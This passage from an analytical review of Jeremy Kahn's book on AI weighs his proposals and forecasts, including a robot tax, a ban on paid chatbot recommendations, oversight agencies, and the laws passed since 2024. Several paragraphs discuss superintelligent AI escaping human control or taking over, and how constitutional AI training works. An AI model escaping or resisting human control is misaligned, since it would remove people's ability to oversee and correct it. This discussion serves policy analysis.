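The book's last chapter is about machines that people might be unable to control. Bob Morris's review, which quotes from the chapter, reports that Kahn discusses the mathematician Irving J. Good and the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil. Vinge thought that once AI could improve itself, its abilities would grow exponentially until they far exceeded humanity's. Unlike Good, he expected such a machine to be extremely hard to control, and wrote that it would be no more a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Kurzweil is mostly optimistic and imagines people working ever more closely with AI, possibly through direct connections to the brain.

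Morris also lists passages on alignment and on constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. Its researchers wrote a set of principles, the constitution, in ordinary language. A model answered harmful requests, criticized its answers against the principles and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the improved versions. A model then compared pairs of answers and picked the one that fit the principles better, and the researchers used those choices for further training. The method reduces the need for people to rate harmful answers, and it lets anyone read the principles. But it relies on a model to judge whether an answer follows them, so a model that misapplies a principle can pass the mistake on.

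Kahn said in the July talk that he considers the risk from superintelligence remote but not zero. Because the loss could be total, he thinks it prudent to spend some money, time and talent on removing the risk, as long as this does not crowd out work on the harms AI already causes. He also thinks nobody should build a superintelligent system until someone has worked out how to control one. To enforce that, regulators would have to inspect what companies are building and set limits.

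A small chance of losing everything justifies some spending, but how much depends on how far the spending would lower the risk. Suppose a research program reduced the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average. If a government values each life at $10 million, the program would be worth up to $80 billion. If it reduced the chance by only one in a billion, it would be worth up to $80 million. Kahn's premises are compatible with either figure, so they could support anything from a modest research grant to one of the largest science programs in history.

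Meeting Kahn's condition on building superintelligence would take much more than "some effort." Regulators would have to recognize a dangerous system before it existed, yet GPT-3's abilities surprised computer scientists after its developers had trained it. A safe limit would therefore have to stop companies well short of superintelligence and bind every country able to build it. Kahn calls the risk remote mainly because he thinks superintelligence is far off. He admits that controlling something smarter than all of humanity is "a hard thing to think about," so he would have little reason to call the risk remote if superintelligence were close.

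### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of Kahn's worry about crowding out. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about the threat to human existence made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group considered more likely than a catastrophe.

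The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. But these results concern public opinion after a few headlines, while Kahn is worried about what researchers and regulators work on. A researcher can care about both kinds of risk and still have time to study only one, and a regulator with a limited budget has the same problem. The experiments make it less likely that talk of extinction draws public attention away from present harms, but they leave open whether it diverts money and staff.

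The two kinds of work also overlap. Regulators with the power to inspect AI companies could look for biased or manipulative chatbots as well as systems that might escape control, so Kahn's proposal for oversight would reduce the competition he fears between the two.

### How soon, and how likely?

In 2024 Kahn told Pioneers of AI that he did not expect AGI within three to five years, but thought it possible in ten and more likely in twenty. He believed that larger language models alone would not produce AGI because reasoning and planning required new algorithms, and that nobody could predict when those would arrive.

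His three-to-five-year period ends between 2027 and 2029, so the forecast could still prove right, but progress since he made it has made that look less likely. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human if the model can complete it half the time. In March 2025 METR put the best model's horizon at about an hour and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate they would reach about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work, in mid-2029, as Kahn's period ends. METR added that progress might have sped up in 2024, which would make that date earlier.

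A long time horizon does not prove that AGI is near. METR's tasks mostly involved software, and a model still fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon. AGI would also have to handle many other kinds of work, some of it hard to score. Kahn may even have been right that AGI needed new methods. Two months after his book appeared, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by trial and error to reason step by step before answering. If that counts as the kind of innovation he had in mind, he was wrong to assume it would take years.

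Experts also disagree about the danger. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, has long warned that AI systems could take over. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent probability that human-level AI could lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Kahn might still call that chance remote, but it is high for an outcome so severe.

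The researchers' figures are guesses that could easily be wrong, since there are no past cases to count. Kahn's estimate is also a guess, and it depends on superintelligence being far off. If AI advances faster than he expected, the risk will grow unless methods of controlling it also improve. His demand that someone learn to control a superintelligence before anyone builds it is easier to defend than his estimate, because it applies whether superintelligence is five years away or fifty.

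## Kahn's proposals and what reviewers said

### Why Kahn will not rely on the companies

Kahn thinks research on how to control a superintelligence must come before anyone builds one. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to do that research, and pledged it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), citing half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team never got close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The company did not respond to his questions. Tech Brew later cited a New Yorker report that put the team's share at about 1 or 2 percent.

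The wording of the pledge made it hard to enforce. OpenAI had promised the computing power "over the next four years," and one source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether this meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. If it meant the last of these, nobody could have proved that OpenAI had broken the pledge until 2027, three years after the team had gone.

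At Fortune's July 2024 event, Kahn said that AI executives ask for regulation and then oppose each actual proposal, including California's Senate Bill 1047 and the European Union's AI Act, though he does not think they are bad people. He was more forgiving on the Alation podcast that autumn. He said the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic feel caught in a race and would like a government to set rules for all of them, while their companies feel bound to keep pushing forward. This doesn't explain the lobbying very well, because a company that wanted rules for everyone would have reason to support a bill that bound everyone. Anthropic has sometimes done so. It wrote in August 2024 that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and a year later it endorsed the bill that followed.

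### Keeping people in the decision

In his publication-day newsletter, Kahn says his most important recommendation is to keep human judgment central in high-stakes decisions, such as those made by police forces and lenders. He writes in the book's introduction that people must be "teammates with AI software, not mere inspectors of its output", so a signature at the end of an automated process would not satisfy him. This requirement is sensible, given how readily people defer to machines, but it is hard to write into law. A regulator would need something to check, such as whether the official saw the evidence, had time to weigh it and ever overruled the software.

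Kahn directs his call for tests of people working with AI at the companies that sell professional software. He told Alation that the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a medical AI system based on tests on old data, without proof that patients do better when doctors use it. He wants the standard to be better outcomes for patients, with an equivalent standard for other professions.

Sangani, the podcast's host, asked who would define a good outcome, since an insurer and a patient may want different things. Kahn would leave much of this to professional bodies, which he thinks have no interest in lowering standards. But they may have an interest in setting standards too high. Kahn hopes copilots will let bookkeepers do accountants' work, and an accountants' association has little reason to approve a copilot that does this.

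### Rules for chatbots

Kahn wants the law to require AI companies to reveal far more about how they train their models and to admit independent auditors, so that hidden slants can be countered. The audits would probably help more than the disclosure. Nobody fully knows what a network has learned from its data, so a description of the data can't settle whether a chatbot favors one side. An auditor can ask the chatbot the same political question a thousand times in different words and count the answers, though someone still has to decide what a neutral answer is.

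Kahn also wants the Federal Trade Commission and other regulators to outlaw payments that lead a chatbot to recommend a product, send users to a website or endorse a viewpoint. In his example, a user asks an assistant to buy the best running shoes, and it orders the brand that paid the most. On the Alation podcast he was less strict, saying that if governments do allow advertisers to influence answers, the companies must at least disclose it. Disclosure is a much weaker protection, because users would learn that somebody paid but not what the chatbot would otherwise have recommended.

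Microsoft put ads in its Bing chatbot in 2023, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in February 2026 for American users of its free and cheapest plans. OpenAI says it labels the ads, keeps them apart from the answers and does not let them influence what the chatbot writes. Kahn's proposed ban would not cover such ads, but they still create the conflict of interest he hoped to avoid by encouraging subscriptions, because a company that depends on ads gains from keeping people talking. Subscriptions only partly solve this problem, because a companion app that charges by the month also profits from users who can't do without it.

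In his boldest proposal for chatbots, Kahn suggests that regulators could require them to challenge misinformed beliefs and raise opposing views, to break filter bubbles. He points to Project Debater, an IBM system that could find evidence for both sides of an argument. The proposal is in tension with his complaint that chatbots dodge political questions by mentioning strong opinions on both sides, although he presumably wants them to present evidence rather than avoid the question.

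The larger problem is that officials would decide which beliefs count as misinformed. In the United States, that would invite a First Amendment challenge. In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only politically neutral language models, and his order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of dogma. Kahn's mandate would give each new administration similar influence over everyone's chatbot.

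### Who would pay the robot tax?

The robot tax would fall on employers, to push them toward using AI to complement workers. Some economists suggested formulas to Kahn that compared a machine's competitive advantage with that of workers, but he doubted that a tax agency could calculate them. He told Alation that his own version was cruder and easier to use. It would apply to a company that deploys AI and makes mass layoffs while its profits grow. Officials would not have to prove that AI caused the layoffs, and a failing business would be exempt.

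Kahn has not settled on the trigger. He refers to growing sales in his summary of the book, he told Alation it was profits, and he told the Washington AI Network that both should be growing. Five invented companies show why the choice matters. All use AI, and the first four start with 1,000 employees.

| Company | Sales | Profits | Staff | Taxed on the sales test | Taxed on the profits test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
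| A | Up | Up | Lays off 200 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Up | Up | Stops replacing people who leave | No | No |
| C | Flat | Up | Lays off 200 | No | Yes |
| D | Up | Up | Lays off 200 for reasons unrelated to AI | Yes | Yes |
| E | Up | Up | New firm that never hires many people | No | No |

Company B is the most serious gap. If a tenth of its staff leave each year and it fills none of the posts, it shrinks from 1,000 people to 810 in two years without any layoffs. The 2026 evidence makes this the more worrying route, because weakness in jobs exposed to AI has shown up mostly in the hiring of young people. Company C matters too, because a firm in a stagnant market can automate purely to cut costs.

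Company D would pay even though AI had nothing to do with its layoffs. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether AI caused a firm's layoffs. In a Carnegie Endowment discussion, the writer Brian Merchant noted that even Altman accuses many companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they may have wanted for other reasons. Kahn avoids that dispute by ignoring why the layoffs happened. But most large companies now use some AI, so in practice he has designed a tax on mass layoffs at growing firms, which might make them wary of hiring. Sangani raised a similar worry about side effects. He said that after a US law required labels on food containing sesame, some manufacturers added sesame flour to their products to avoid having to clean their production lines.

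Congress could tax falling headcount instead of layoffs, which would make Company B pay. But the tax would also penalize firms that use AI to complement their workers, as Kahn wants, if their sales grew too slowly to keep all their more productive staff busy.

According to the blog post *The Companies Disrupting Your Job Are Now Proposing Rules to Protect It*, OpenAI itself proposed robot taxes in a policy paper in April 2026. By Kahn's reasoning, that means little until a legislature drafts a bill and OpenAI has to take a position on it.

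### A national agency and an international one

Kahn wants a strong national agency to oversee AI development. In *Elon Musk's $6 billion xAI fundraise shows he's serious* (2024), he argues that the agency needs enough expertise and authority to keep companies from building systems that pose extreme risks. These include systems capable enough to help people make bioweapons and systems that give dangerous medical advice because they aren't capable enough. In return, he would accept slightly slower development and more obstacles to releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

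Kahn told Alation that because the technology changes quickly, Congress should set general principles and leave the details to an agency that can revise its rules without a new law. The Supreme Court had made this harder a few months earlier, in June 2024, when it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Congress would therefore have to spell out the powers it gave the agency.

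Internationally, Kahn wants common standards and an agency that helps countries deploy AI safely and calls out those that don't. He thinks this is possible because "we've successfully regulated nuclear, biological, and chemical technologies before." Those three efforts had very different results, and much of the difference comes from verification. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium and plutonium, which are hard to produce and give off radiation. Chemical weapons inspectors visit declared factories, and they watched governments destroy their declared stockpiles, the last of them in 2023. The treaty against biological weapons has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons program, which was easier to hide because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

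AI is partly like the nuclear case. Training the largest models takes vast numbers of specialized chips. Few companies can make these chips, and big data centers are hard to hide, so inspectors could count chips somewhat as they count nuclear material. But they could not tell what the chips were doing, since the same hardware can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check a developer's account of the training run. Even if rival governments agreed to that, it would catch only large runs. AI looks more like biology in that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, and a finished model is a file that people can copy.

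How much verification Kahn's proposed agency needs depends on its purpose. To expose a country whose banks use biased lending software, it could audit the software without counting any chips. Stopping every country from building a superintelligence would require controls at least as good as those for nuclear technology. In *The atom bomb or the airliner?* (2023), Kahn noted that Microsoft preferred to compare AI with cars and airlines rather than with nuclear energy. That comparison suited Microsoft, but it also fits most of the harms in his book better. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft design before it carries passengers and investigate crashes, and neither job requires monitoring who is building what around the world.

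### What governments have done since 2024

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as an incident causing at least $500 million in damage. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in September 2024. Kahn told Alation that the bill was a step in the right direction, and that its only really unreasonable feature was that California was acting alone. But he sympathized with businesses that might have become liable for flaws already in a model they had bought and adapted, and he mentioned developers' fear of criminal charges. Late amendments had already removed the criminal penalties and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting a model.

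Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's yearly independent audits, the part of that bill closest to Kahn's own proposal.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to Kahn's main recommendation. Its high-risk category includes many uses of AI in policing, credit scoring and welfare, and companies must design these systems so that a person can oversee and overrule them. The overseers must also be made aware of automation bias. The Act does not cover military AI. It entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages. Bans on a few practices took effect in February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models, including a public summary of their training data, followed that August. Schenker, in *Interview Of The Week*, said the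 high-risk rules would apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them until December 2027.

Before the 2024 presidential election, Kahn expected little regulation if Trump won, and Trump revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Congress has since produced drafts that resemble parts of Kahn's program. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), a bipartisan House draft in June would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, although a Democrat had co-written it. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did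 too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

By September, Senate negotiators wanted to go further. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. That is close to the strong regulator Kahn asked for. He also wants one federal law instead of fifty state ones, but a weak federal law that overrode state laws would leave Americans with less protection than they have now. After Democratic gains in the November midterms, Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that a federal standard was possible, but did not expect the patchwork of state laws to end.

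### The reviews

The book received mostly favorable but short reviews, and none seems to have come from a major newspaper or academic journal. In May 2024 Publishers Weekly called it "one of the more convincing assessments of how AI will transform society" and described its advice as a helpful roadmap. Kirkus Reviews praised its solid analysis and called it a fair-minded, plainspoken guide. But the Kirkus reviewer thought the book was weakest on how to devise its "Goldilocks" solutions and put them into practice. The reviewer said that political institutions had not dealt well with technology so far, and that Kahn's hint that society might agree on limits seemed "more hopeful than realistic."

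getAbstract, which sells book summaries, gave it an editorial rating of 9 and liked its concrete examples. The blogger Bob Morris called it brilliant, though his review mostly quotes and lists passages and does not test Kahn's arguments. The British publisher's page carries praise from Ashlee Vance, Bethany McLean and Brad Stone, but these are endorsements, from journalists who had each worked at Fortune or Bloomberg, as Kahn had. Among readers on Goodreads, about 72 percent of nearly 400 ratings were four or five stars. One reader found the conclusion "a little light". It runs to only four pages, although Kahn also outlines policies throughout the book.

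The Kirkus objection is fairer to some of the proposals than to others. Kahn names a regulator to police paid recommendations, gives the robot tax a test that officials could apply, and has a plausible plan for keeping an agency's rules up to date. He is much less convincing about why a legislature would pass any of it. If the companies fight every bill, somebody has to outweigh them, and Kahn says people should use their power as customers, employees and voters. Employees may well be able to influence how their own firm uses a copilot, but it is harder to see how they would bring about inspections of data centers in a rival country.

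Kirkus was too pessimistic about governments in general, since the EU and California have passed laws, but its description fits Congress well so far. The two laws mostly require companies to assess risks, document what they do and make sure a person can step in. Neither contains a robot tax or a general ban on paid recommendations, either of which would cost companies money more directly.
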